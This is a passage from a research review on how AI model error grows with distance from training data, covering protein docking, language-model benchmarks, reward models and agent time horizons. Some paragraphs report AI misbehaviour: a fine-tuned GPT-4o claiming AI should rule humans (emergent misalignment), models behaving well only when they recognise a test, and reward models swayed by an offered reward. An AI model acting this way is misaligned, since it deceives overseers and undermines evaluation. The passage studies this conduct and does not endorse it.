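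The performance measure can also change the shape of such a curve. *AtomNet PoseRanker* describes a network that separates good ligand positions from bad ones and tests it on three splits of the data, with test proteins progressively less similar to the training proteins. AUROC fell from 0.93 to 0.90 and then 0.89, with most of the loss in the first step. The area under the precision–recall curve, which gives more weight to mistakes among the top-ranked positions, fell from 0.47 to 0.45 and then 0.39, with most of the loss in the second. The same network's error therefore appears to level off with distance by the first measure and to accelerate by the second. In *Quality Assessment of Protein Docking Models Based on Graph Neural Network*, tightening the limit on sequence identity between training and test proteins from 40% to 30% lowered performance only slightly.

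For some inputs, error falls with distance from the training data. *An evaluation methodology for machine learning-based tandem mass spectra similarity prediction* tests a network that estimates how similar two molecules are, on a scale from 0 to 1, from their mass spectra (patterns of fragment weights). As the molecules became less like the training data, the typical error fell from 0.16 to 0.11 for pairs with a true similarity of 0.4 to 0.5. It rose from 0.16 to 0.30 for pairs between 0.7 and 0.8, and from 0.18 to 0.23 for pairs below 0.1. The network would produce this pattern if its estimates drifted towards a constant, as Kang and colleagues found in other networks, and that constant was near the middle of the scale. Its estimates for unfamiliar molecules would then be nearly right for moderately similar pairs and wrong for very similar or very different ones.

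## Language models and semantic distance

Because the Protein Data Bank is public, researchers could calculate how unfamiliar each test complex was. They usually can't do this for leading language models, because most developers don't disclose their training text. Researchers also have no agreed way to measure the distance between texts. "The bank raised its rates" is closer in meaning to "Lenders now charge more", with which it shares no words, than to "The bank raised its flood wall", with which it shares four.

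Most of the useful evidence therefore comes from models with public training data and from small models that researchers train themselves.

### Rare concepts and rare facts

Researchers can avoid measuring distance by counting how often a topic occurs in the training data. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) did this for 4,029 concepts, such as bird species and car models, in public collections of captioned images. Their main counts included an image only if its caption mentioned the concept and a separate program recognised it in the picture. They compared these counts with the performance of ten CLIP models and 24 models that generate images from text.

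Performance rose in a roughly straight line with the logarithm of frequency. For a CLIP model that classifies images, this means

accuracy ≈ a + b · log₁₀(f)

where f is the number of training images that show the concept, and a and b are constants for that model. Suppose b is 10 percentage points and accuracy is 50% on concepts with 10,000 images. Accuracy is then 40% on concepts with 1,000 images and 30% on those with 100, while reaching 70% takes a million. The amount of data needed grows exponentially with the desired accuracy, which is the "exponential" in the paper's title.

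In this example, error rises by 10 points with each tenfold drop in frequency f, so it grows linearly, not exponentially, if we define distance as −log₁₀ f. If we define distance as 1/f, the error curve flattens as distance increases.

Common concepts may also have more training images that closely resemble the test images, and this similarity could have produced the trend. To check, Udandarao and colleagues started with 200 million images, removed the 50 million most similar to the test sets, and trained a CLIP model on the rest. A concept's frequency still predicted how well the model did on it.

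However, the straight line describes averages over groups of concepts. Suppose a model learns each concept suddenly, once it has seen enough images of it, and the number it needs varies across concepts from ten to ten million, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. Average accuracy would still follow a straight line, even though accuracy on each concept would jump.

Error is likely to rise in something close to a jump for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that a base model, meaning a language model before developers refine its behaviour, should have an error rate on such facts at least as high as the share of them that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, we would expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

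Facts that appear only once matter because they indicate how many facts the data leave out. If 20 of 100 randomly chosen mentions of birthdays are of people who come up only once, there is about a 20% chance that the next mention will be of someone new. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate.

Kalai and colleagues' proof compares generating statements with judging them. Suppose a model judges a mixture of half true statements and half random false ones, and gets a share e of them wrong. The share of false statements it generates is then at least

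2e − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| and |E| are the numbers of possible valid and false statements, and δ measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the true frequencies. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is about 1/364, and δ is typically small in base models. A model that can't recognise a fifth of the true birthdays misjudges about 10% of the mixture, so it generates at least about 20% false statements.

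This result does not depend on semantic distance. A stranger's name may differ from a celebrity's by one letter, but the celebrity's birthday doesn't help a model guess the stranger's. The model can avoid the error by answering "I don't know," but Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks discourage this answer because they score it zero, the same as a wrong answer.

Rarity also affects tasks in which the prompt contains everything needed to find the answer. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on tasks such as translating sentences out of Pig Latin. Both were more accurate when the correct answer was more probable text. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, in a simple cipher task, GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the answer was a probable sentence but only 13% when it was an improbable string of words. *When a language model is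 optimized for reasoning* (2024) found that OpenAI's o1, a later model that reasons at length before answering, was still sensitive to probability. Its accuracy on shift ciphers, which move every letter the same number of places through the alphabet, was 92% for the most probable answers and 47% for the least probable.

A reasoner that combines uncertain evidence with prior expectations would make similar errors. Suppose a coded message fits the correct sentence 1,000 times as well as a more ordinary alternative, and the reasoner chooses each sentence with a probability equal to its posterior probability.

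| How much more probable the rival is beforehand | Odds in favour of the correct sentence | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 100 to 1 | 1% |
| 100 times | 10 to 1 | 9% |
| 1,000 times | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 10,000 times | 1 to 10 | 91% |

Each tenfold drop in the correct sentence's relative probability multiplies the odds of error by ten. The error rate therefore follows a logistic curve in the logarithm of that probability. The accuracies for GPT-4 and o1 are consistent with this curve, but two values at the ends of a range don't determine its shape between them.

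### Similarity to the training text

*Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance* (Yauney, Reif and Mimno, 2023) tests more directly whether models do better on tasks that resemble their training text. It uses three models with public pretraining data. Pythia-6.9B was trained on the Pile, a large collection of mostly English text, and T5 v1.1 XL was trained on a set of web pages called C4. Flan-T5 XL is a version of T5 with further training on more than 1,800 tasks.

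They compared each model's scores on BIG-bench Lite, a varied set of difficult tasks, with six measures of similarity between the task and the training text. One was the KL divergence between the frequencies of word pairs in the two. Another, MAUVE, compares the embeddings of two collections of texts. The table gives rank correlations for models given no worked examples in the prompt.

| Measure | Expected sign if similarity helps | Pythia-6.9B | T5 v1.1 XL | Flan-T5 XL |
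|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence of word pairs | − | −0.06 | −0.10 | −0.67 |
| MAUVE score | + | −0.36 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Cosine similarity to the closest training text | + | 0.08 | −0.10 | 0.14 |
| Average cosine similarity to the closest 1,000 | + | 0.07 | −0.05 | 0.19 |
| Perplexity of the question | − | 0.09 | −0.13 | −0.16 |
| Perplexity of the correct answer | − | 0.44 | 0.09 | −0.21 |

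Most of the correlations are weak, and several have the wrong sign. None was statistically significant after Yauney and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, not even the −0.67. But the test could easily miss a moderate effect of similarity. The reported p-values imply about 16 tasks, and with so few, a correlation would have to exceed roughly 0.7 in magnitude to be significant after the correction.

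The measures are also inconsistent with one another. A task's MAUVE score and its cosine similarity to the closest training text should both be higher for tasks more similar to the training data, but their correlation across tasks was −0.48 for C4 and −0.38 for the Pile. Neither correlation is significant, but there is no evidence here that the two measures capture the same thing.

Comparing error across different tasks confuses the effect of distance from the training data with the effect of task difficulty. Yauney and colleagues showed this with posts from two online forums, one about bicycles and one about theoretical computer science. Pythia could identify which forum an English post came from, but its accuracy was about chance at identifying whether a post was written before or after noon. The posts were equally similar to the training data in both tasks.

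Similarity did matter when they held the task fixed. They translated a growing share of each forum post from English into another language, and performance tended to fall smoothly as less English remained. They found the same trend when they translated a harder task, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. This is better evidence than the comparison across tasks, but a smooth decline could still fit several of the rival curves. The share of translated text is also a poor measure of semantic distance, because a good translation changes the wording much more than the meaning.

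Yauney and colleagues leave open the possibility that similarity helps. They suggest that all the benchmark tasks may be so close to the training data that the remaining differences hardly matter, or that similarity matters more in models with over 7 billion parameters.

Kirchenbauer, Honke and colleagues (2024), in *LMD3*, looked for the effect at a finer scale. They split the Pile into about 3.5 billion short passages and estimated how densely these surround a test passage x in an embedding space:

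density(x) = (1/N) Σ K(x, xᵢ)

where N is the number of training passages xᵢ, and K is a weight that shrinks with distance. Computing the whole sum would have been too expensive, so they combined the 1,000 nearest passages with a random sample of the rest.

The two parts gave opposite results for passages drawn from the Pile. Where the nearest neighbours were denser, Pythia's perplexity was clearly lower, as expected. Where the random passages were denser, perplexity was slightly higher. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest that a passage close to many random passages may not be close to anything in particular. The nearest neighbours make up only 1,000 parts in 3.5 billion of the combined estimate, so the random passages dominate it. A standard density estimate can therefore rise with perplexity even when nearby training text helps.

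The evidence was weaker for MMLU, a collection of exam questions not taken from the Pile. Density didn't predict the perplexity of the questions and only slightly predicted the perplexity of the correct answers.

Very close matches had a clearer effect. Kirchenbauer and colleagues added paraphrases of 1,000 MMLU test questions to the data they used to fine-tune Llama 2 7B. Accuracy on those questions rose, and rose further when they also added exact copies. Because they changed the training data themselves, this is good evidence that nearby examples cause better performance. But it concerns distances close to zero, so it shows little about how error grows among questions that are all fairly far from the training data.

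### Models trained on an artificial language

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) studied chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. They controlled the training data completely by training small models on an artificial language.

Each problem consists of a string of letters and usually two transformations. F1 replaces every letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, and F2 moves the first letter to the end. Given APPL, F1 and F2, the model should write NCCY as its intermediate step and CCYN as its answer. The table shows how models did on four kinds of problem. Edit distance is roughly the share of characters you would have to change to correct the output.

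| Test problems | Fully correct | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| Same transformations as in training | 100% | 0 |
| New combination of familiar transformations | 0.01% | 0.13 |
| One familiar and one new transformation | 0% | 0.17 |
| Only new transformations | 0% | 0.30 |

If only a perfect solution counts, this looks like a threshold. Measured by edit distance, the same outputs get worse gradually.

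The problems with new transformations don't test reasoning fairly, because neither a model nor a person could know what F2 does if it never occurs in training. The problems with new combinations are more informative, because the models had been trained on both transformations and on every pairing except the one in the test. The models wrote the intermediate step correctly every time, but almost always gave the wrong final answer.

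In another test, models trained only on F1 followed by F2 had to apply F2 followed by F1. All their answers were correct, but all their intermediate steps were wrong. The two orders always give the same answer, so the models could succeed by repeating the procedure they had learned. Zhao and colleagues then replaced F1 with a transformation that reverses the string, which makes the order matter, and the models got every answer wrong when the order was swapped.

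Changing the length of the strings also produced a misleadingly smooth curve. The models had trained only on four-letter strings. The last column gives the edit distance for a model that always writes four letters but makes no other mistake.

| Letters in the string | Correct answers | Edit distance of the answer | Edit distance if the answer always has four letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 0.500 | 0.500 |
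| 3 | 0% | 0.254 | 0.250 |
| 4 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0% | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 6 | 0% | 0.334 | 0.333 |

The match is almost exact, and Zhao and colleagues confirm that the models added or dropped letters to reach the length they were trained on. The models make the same mistake at every new length, but the edit distance rises steadily because more letters are missing or extra.

Zhao and colleagues propose a different curve for length, in which success falls as a Gaussian:

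error = ε₀ + (1 − ε₀) · (1 − exp(−(L − L₀)²/2σ²))

where L is the test length, L₀ the training length, ε₀ the error at that length, and σ a width to fit. They describe it as a modelling assumption, and the results in the table don't support it. A Gaussian that gives an edit distance of 0.20 for five letters would give 0.59 for six, but the measured value was 0.33.

### Exponential decay under noise

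The best evidence for an exponential relationship comes from the noise tests. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned two larger pretrained models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on the artificial task, then added noise to the prompts, for example by inserting, deleting or replacing tokens. The table shows the share of fully correct outputs.

| Noise level | LLaMA3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
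| 5% | 32.3% | 10.0% |
| 10% | 17.7% | 5.1% |
| 15% | 9.3% | 2.4% |
| 20% | 4.7% | 1.2% |
| 25% | 2.3% | 0.5% |
| 30% | 1.1% | 0.2% |

Above 5% noise, each additional 5 percentage points of noise roughly halves the success rate, so success decays almost exponentially. The first 5 points have a much larger effect, eliminating 68% of LLaMA3-8B's successes and 90% of Qwen3-14B's. A single exponential through LLaMA3-8B's first and last values would predict 47% success at 5% noise, well above the measured 32%.

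The pattern is closer to exponential decay of success than exponential growth of error. The noise level also doesn't measure semantic distance, because inserting a meaningless token into a prompt is a different kind of change from asking about an unfamiliar subject.

Zhao and colleagues also offer a theorem in which success decays exponentially with novelty. They score the novelty of a problem as

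T = α · (letters new to their position) + β · (new transformations) + γ · (1 if the combination is new, otherwise 0)

where α, β and γ are positive weights, and derive the bound

success ≤ exp(−κ(T − τ))

for positive constants κ and τ. The proof assumes that each novelty multiplies the success rate by a fixed factor below one, independently of the others. Adding novelties then multiplies the factors together, so the exponential follows directly from the assumption.

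The theorem presents τ as a threshold beyond which success decays, but the proof sets τ = ln(π₀)/κ, where π₀ is the success rate on familiar problems. Since π₀ can't exceed 1, τ is zero or negative, so the bound starts to fall as soon as novelty rises above zero.

The experiments can't confirm the exponential either, because a single new combination already reduced success to 0.01% in the models trained from scratch. After fine-tuning, Qwen3-14B also got 0.01% of new combinations right, but LLaMA3-8B got 8.5%. The same novelty cut success by a factor of about 10,000 in one model and 12 in the other, so κ would have to differ greatly between models.

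Zhao and colleagues conclude that the shift from the training data matters more than a model's size or design. The models they trained from scratch had between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters and could be criticized as too small to represent leading systems, but the narrow training data are probably a bigger problem. A model trained only on four-letter strings gets no evidence that length can vary, however large it is. When Zhao and colleagues packed the training text in a way that exposed models to more lengths, performance on new lengths improved. Models also learned an unfamiliar transformation quickly when it made up only about 0.015% of the data in further training.

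Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that an artificial language may not capture the richness of natural language, and that failures in realistic settings may be subtler and depend more on the task. Leading models train on far more varied text, in which people combine familiar operations in many ways.

### Large shifts that do little harm

In natural language, some of the largest changes of subject cause few errors. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) studied reward models, which developers use to judge which of two responses better follows an instruction and to train other models. Clymer and colleagues built 69 distribution shifts in eight categories. For each, they fine-tuned a reward model on one dataset and tested it on another.

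Few people would call programming and American history close in meaning. After fine-tuning on Python programming, a reward model based on LLaMA-30B still chose the better response to questions about American history 84% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. One trained on easy visual puzzles reached 75% on much harder ones.

Reward models also often failed on instructions that differed from ordinary ones only by a sentence offering a reward for an incorrect answer. In one simplified example, the prompt asks for an animal that barks, forbids answering in capitals, and offers $100 for an answer in capitals.

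Clymer and colleagues attribute this to the reward models' typical preference for responses with low perplexity, which resemble common internet text. A good answer about history usually has lower perplexity than a bad one, so this preference works even in a distant subject. It fails when a prompt makes the wrong response sound more natural, even if the subject is familiar. The error depends on whether the learned preference and the intended rule still favour the same answer, as with the earlier classifier that could learn either to recognise cats or to rely on a red pixel.

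Clymer and colleagues then selected the 15 most difficult shifts as a benchmark. Several methods that use the model's internal representations did better than standard fine-tuning, but they were still close to chance or below it on 6 of the 15. Because the benchmark includes only the most difficult shifts, that proportion doesn't show how often reward models fail in general.

GENIES also separates poor generalisation from lack of ability. It divides a model's accuracy on the new task by the accuracy it reaches after tuning on that task. Suppose a model scores 57% on a difficult subject after training on a different one, and only 60% after training on the subject itself. The ratio is 95%, so most of its errors come from the subject's difficulty. Plotting error against distance alone would make all of them look like an effect of distance.

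Training on one narrow subject can also change a model's behaviour on distant subjects. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws and not disclose them to the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to some questions unrelated to code, for instance claiming that AI should rule over humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. Similar training didn't have this effect when the user's request said that the insecure code was for a security class.

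Emergent misalignment doesn't fit the idea that the effect of training weakens steadily with semantic distance, as it would under Shepard's law. The two sets of code were about equally far from questions about AI and humans, but only training on one of them changed the model's answers. A plausible explanation is that the model learned something general about the character it should play, and that the code's stated purpose affected how sinister that character was.

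Models can also answer questions that look very different from anything in their fine-tuning data. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and one that they called only "City 50337". The distances were consistent with Paris, but no training document included this fact. The model could often identify the city and answer questions about its country or food. In another task, models trained only on pairs of inputs and outputs could write Python code for the function that connected them.

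One explanation is that fine-tuning only had to link the new label to the model's existing concept of Paris. The model had already learned what people eat there, so a question about food was close to its earlier training even though it was far from the fine-tuning text. If so, researchers who measure distance in the text alone would overestimate how unfamiliar the question is.

But this ability was unreliable. Treutlein and colleagues found that models were much better at predicting data like the training examples than at stating what the examples implied, and GPT-3.5 never learned to define some functions. In a follow-up check, how well models computed a function on unfamiliar numbers had a correlation of only about 0.16 with how well they defined it. Performance under one shift was therefore a poor guide to performance under another, even for the same function.

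### Broadening the training set for alignment

These findings matter to developers who train a model to behave well in ordinary conversations and hope it will behave equally well when much more is at stake. One proposal is to add examples of high-stakes decisions to the training data, such as whether to evade human control or what to do with an opportunity to gain power. Developers would also vary details that shouldn't matter, such as the setting or the length of the conversation.

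The argument for this proposal compares making ethical decisions with recognising forks. A network trained on forks with three and five tines might still make mistakes on one with four, because it falls in a gap in the training data. A fork with two tines might look ordinary in every other way but fall outside the training data in the one respect that matters, its number of tines. Adding examples of both would help, and the developer would have to consider which unusual cases are likely.

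A common reply is that nobody knows how to apply this to language models. The tines on a fork can be counted, but no one has a list of the dimensions along which conversations vary, or a good test of whether a prompt is in-distribution. Perplexity seems almost circular as a test, because it only measures how improbable a text is under the model itself.

Training on a broader range of inputs may also require an enormous number of examples. Making each side of the earlier 100-dimensional cube 10% longer multiplies its volume by about 14,000, so covering it as densely would take about 14,000 times as many examples. This is less of a problem if only a few abstract dimensions matter, and supporters of broader training point out that language models seem to represent qualities such as honesty internally. But a model might also represent the narrower quality of being honest when someone can check,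 and training could strengthen that instead.

Another objection is that unusual scenarios can look artificial. A model might learn that such scenarios are tests, and behave well only when it thinks it is being tested. By one account, Anthropic tried roughly this kind of training with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the model became more likely to recognise evaluations.

Zhao and colleagues' fine-tuning results give some reason for optimism, since models learned a new transformation from a few examples. GENIES suggests that the choice of examples matters at least as much as their variety. Adding more subjects wouldn't teach a reward model to ignore an offer of $100 if the most natural response were correct in every example.

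### Scores on unfamiliar games

Tests of 2026 models give another reason to doubt that novelty alone determines error. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of interactive games without instructions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the benchmark tests whether a system can explore an environment, build a model of how it works, identify goals and plan how to reach them.

When ARC Prize released the benchmark in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.50%, according to the April revision of its launch paper. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% using the standard harness, the software that passes information between the model and the game (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). The failure rate thus fell from 99.5% to 37.3% in about six months.

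The rise could mean that newer models handle unfamiliar games better, or that their training data include more games of this kind, which would make the test less novel for them. Outsiders can't tell these explanations apart without access to the training data. Either way, one generation's error rate is a poor predictor of the next generation's performance on the same tasks.

Changing only the harness avoids this ambiguity because the model's training data stay the same. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a harness that retains the model's earlier reasoning and compacts long histories. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's.

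The difference was also large for GPT-6 Astra, which scored 62.7% on the standard harness and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves its hidden reasoning between calls. The adapter didn't bring the games any closer to GPT-6 Astra's training data, so distance can't explain why the model failed so much more often without it.

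## Errors that multiply over steps

The games in ARC-AGI-3 take many moves, and each move is another chance to go wrong. According to a well-known argument, language models must fail at long outputs because their success rate falls exponentially with the number of steps. This argument is about output length, but it is easily confused with the claim that error grows exponentially with distance from the training data.

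Suppose a model gets each of n steps wrong with probability e and can never repair a mistake. If the mistakes are independent, the whole output is correct with probability

(1 − e)^n

If the error rate per step, e, is 1%, the model completes 10 steps correctly 90% of the time, 100 steps 37% of the time and 500 steps 0.7% of the time. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) traces the best-known version of this argument to a 2022 paper by Yann LeCun, who also co-wrote the paper arguing that networks almost always extrapolate.

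In this formula, the probability of success decays exponentially with the number of steps, but there is no term for distance from the training distribution. A model could fail this way while writing a long text of an entirely familiar kind, and an unfamiliar question might need only one step. Long outputs can also be unfamiliar because of their length, as they were for the small models trained only on four-letter strings. But those models also failed on shorter strings, which accumulating mistakes can't explain.

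### Repairs and decisive steps

Miranda accepts the algebra but questions whether errors occur at a constant rate, are independent and can't be repaired. Suppose the model has a 1% chance of going off track at each step and, once off track, a 10% chance per step of getting back. The probability of being on track then levels off at 0.10/(0.10 + 0.01), or 91%, whereas without recovery it would fall to 37% after 100 steps. Miranda expects such recovery in systems with a strict checker, such as the program that accepts or rejects proofs written in the language Lean, because the model can go back and try again. Miranda proposes fitting both formulas to real success rates but doesn't report any fits.

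Another objection is that only some steps are decisive. By one estimate, a wrong choice matters at 5–10% of a language model's tokens, and the rest are easy to predict. If one token in ten is decisive and the model gets 1% of those wrong, a 1,000-token answer succeeds 37% of the time, compared with 0.004% if every token carried the same risk. However, success still falls exponentially with length if the number of decisive tokens grows in proportion to it. Concentrating the same expected number of mistakes in fewer tokens doesn't help either. A 10% risk at each of 100 tokens gives a slightly lower chance of success than a 1% risk at each of 1,000.

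Mistakes also aren't independent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reviews evidence on agents, which are language models that use tools over many steps. In repeated runs of the same tasks, a tool call that departed from the standard path raised by 22.7 percentage points the chance that the next call would too. In another system, GPT-4's edits to code eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. The second comparison is weaker evidence, because failed edits are more common on harder tasks. In the paper's simple model of these effects, long-run success depends mainly on how often the agent detects and repairs its mistakes.

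*Faith and Fate* (2023) makes an influential argument that errors accumulate in tasks built from smaller ones. It considers long multiplication, in which a model multiplies one number by each digit of another and then adds the results. Suppose the model always adds correctly but has a fixed chance of getting each smaller product wrong. Wrong products could still add up to the right answer by luck, but that chance shrinks by a factor of ten with each extra digit. The probability of a wrong answer therefore approaches 100% as the second number gets longer.

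The proof describes what happens as problems get longer for a model with a fixed error rate, so it doesn't establish how long a problem a better model can solve. It also doesn't apply to a model that uses a calculator for the whole multiplication. Later models have become much better at other kinds of long tasks. GPT-4 succeeded on about half of software tasks that take a skilled person 4 minutes, while Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on about half of those that take about 12 hours.

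### The half-life of an AI agent

These figures come from the research organisation METR, which times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then runs AI agents on the same tasks. METR fits a curve to each agent's results to find the task length at which predicted success is 50%, called the 50% time horizon (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). Task length is the time a person needs, not the time the agent takes. METR is best known for finding that this horizon has grown exponentially from one generation of models to the next, which is separate from any exponential growth in error.

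The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that each agent has a constant chance of failing per minute of human time. The 50% horizon h is then a half-life, and success on a task of length t is

2^(−t/h)

Doubling a task's length squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth of it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough to 0.32 given the noise.

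People didn't fit the model as well. Their success rate was about 50% on 1.5-hour tasks and above 20% on 12-hour tasks. Ord gives the constant-rate prediction for 12 hours as 6.25%, but 12 hours is eight half-lives, so the prediction should be about 0.4% and the mismatch is larger than he suggests. He notes that the mismatch could come from averaging people of different ability.

Claude Opus 4.5 also departed from the constant-failure-rate model. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on METR's original tasks. With that 50% horizon, a constant failure rate would put the 80% horizon at about 93 minutes. Success therefore seems to fall more gradually with task length than an exponential with the same 50% horizon, with more failures on short tasks and more successes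 on long ones.

But neither figure is a direct observation. METR reads both off a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length:

success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β controls the slope. The 80% horizon is h · (1/4)^(1/β), so the ratio between the horizons depends entirely on the fitted slope. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives two reasons to distrust it. Until March 2026, a mistake in the fitting made every slope too shallow, and the figures for Claude Opus 4.5 date from before the correction. The fit is also very sensitive to occasional failures on easy tasks. When METR counted every attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 at tasks under 15 minutes as a success, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 and its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours. The ratio rose from about 0.10 to at least 0.22, so a few odd failures on easy tasks accounted for much of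 the gap from Ord's 0.32.

The sample was also small, with only 14 of the original 170 tasks taking 8 hours or longer. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. At the bottom of that range, a constant failure rate would predict an 80% horizon of 35 minutes, not far from METR's estimate of 27. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the set to 228 tasks, 31 of which took 8 hours or longer.

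### Whether the failure rate falls during a task

Hamilton (2026) reanalysed METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds one parameter to the exponential:

success = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

Here s sets the scale. The failure rate is constant if κ is 1, falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1, and rises if κ is above 1. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. These results persuaded Ord to abandon the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026).

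The Weibull and logistic curves fit about equally well, each doing better for seven of the models Hamilton compared. The table shows why they are hard to tell apart. It gives the success rates predicted by Ord's original model and by these two curves when both pass through Claude Opus 4.5's two reported horizons.

| Task length | Constant failure rate | Logistic | Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 99% | 91% | 91% |
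| 27 minutes | 94% | 80% | 80% |
| 93 minutes | 80% | 66% | 67% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 10% | 33% | 29% |
| 30 hours | 1% | 26% | 19% |

The logistic and Weibull curves differ by at most two percentage points up to the midpoint and separate clearly only on very long tasks. METR compared the two curves with several others on tasks that all took 30 hours or less, leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time and predicting the results on it. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model did best, and the Weibull was among several that did similarly well. The comparison didn't include a pure exponential.

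Even a perfectly measured curve couldn't show that the failure rate falls during a task, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent's failure rate is constant within each task, but its half-life is 1 hour on half the tasks and 16 hours on the rest. Its average success rate is 50% at about 3 hours and 80% at about 40 minutes. A single constant rate with the same 50% horizon would give an 80% horizon of 58 minutes. On longer tasks, a larger share of the successes comes from the easier half, so the failure rate appears to fall. Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that every logistic curve of METR's kind with β of 1 or less could come from a mixture of constant rates. The 50% and 80% horizons for Claude Opus 4.5 imply a β of about 0.58, which is within that range.

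Tasks of similar length differ greatly in difficulty. METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, a range near its 50% horizon, and always failed on another third. If it had a 50% chance on each task, six independent runs would all have the same result on only 3% of tasks. Co-folding models showed the same all-or-nothing pattern on protein–ligand complexes.

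Repeated runs can also distinguish the explanations. With a constant failure rate λ, one run of a task of length t succeeds with probability exp(−λt). Two runs both succeed with probability exp(−2λt), the same as one run of a task twice as long. This holds for every λ, so it also holds for a mixture of rates. If the failure rate changes during a task, two successes are as likely as one success on a task that is less than twice as long when the rate rises and more than twice as long when it falls.

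Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no model for which the evidence clearly favoured a falling rate. For the leading models, succeeding twice on a task was typically as likely as succeeding once on a task about 1.3 times as long in the original data and 1.4 times as long in the newer data, which suggests a rising rate. The evidence for a rising rate was statistically clear for all five leading models in the original data, even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches. In the newer data, it was not statistically clear for any of the ten leading models when the analysis included only tasks that people had been timed on.

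The test assumes that runs are independent and that the mix of difficulties stays the same as tasks get longer. We can't confirm either assumption from the data. A rising failure rate could also mean that the difficulty of tasks for agents grows faster than the time people need to do them. Zhao therefore calls for experiments that test the same task at several lengths. Without them, we can't tell from METR's data whether an agent's failure rate rises, falls or stays constant as it works.

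It is also doubtful whether task length should be measured in human minutes, which, like semantic distance, are not necessarily the right scale for a machine. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how difficult METR's tasks are for AI systems and found that difficulty hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. If the failure rate per minute were constant, an agent that succeeds on half of 30-minute tasks would succeed on 95% of 2-minute tasks.

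METR's newer work includes tasks for which length may be a poor guide. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful.

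### When mistakes lead away from the training data

When a system's actions affect its next input, each error can take it further from its training data. Suppose a network learns to drive by copying an expert, a method called imitation learning. The expert stays near the centre of the lane, so most of the training images come from there. When the network steers slightly wrong, its next image comes from a position with fewer training examples. It may then steer worse and drift further from the centre.

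Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analysed this problem in 2010. Suppose the network makes a mistake with probability ε at each step while it is on the expert's path, and a single mistake can spoil every later step. A mistake at step t of a T-step journey then spoils up to T − t + 1 steps, so the expected number of spoiled steps is at most about εT²/2. With ε = 0.1%, that is up to 5 steps on average for a journey of 100 steps and up to 20 for one of 200. The total grows with the square of the journey's length, not exponentially, because each step can be spoiled only once.

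Exponential growth becomes possible when deviations can keep getting larger. Suppose the car's steering error at each step is 1 millimetre plus 10% of its present distance from the expert's path. The error is linear in distance, but each step also adds to the distance:

new distance = 1.1 × old distance + 1 mm

The table compares this car with two others. One always makes a steering error of 1 millimetre, and the other makes the same error but also corrects 5% of its existing deviation at each step.

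| Steps | Corrects 5% | Constant error | Error grows by 10% of distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 mm | 10 mm | 16 mm |
| 50 | 18 mm | 50 mm | 1.2 m |
| 100 | 20 mm | 100 mm | 138 m |

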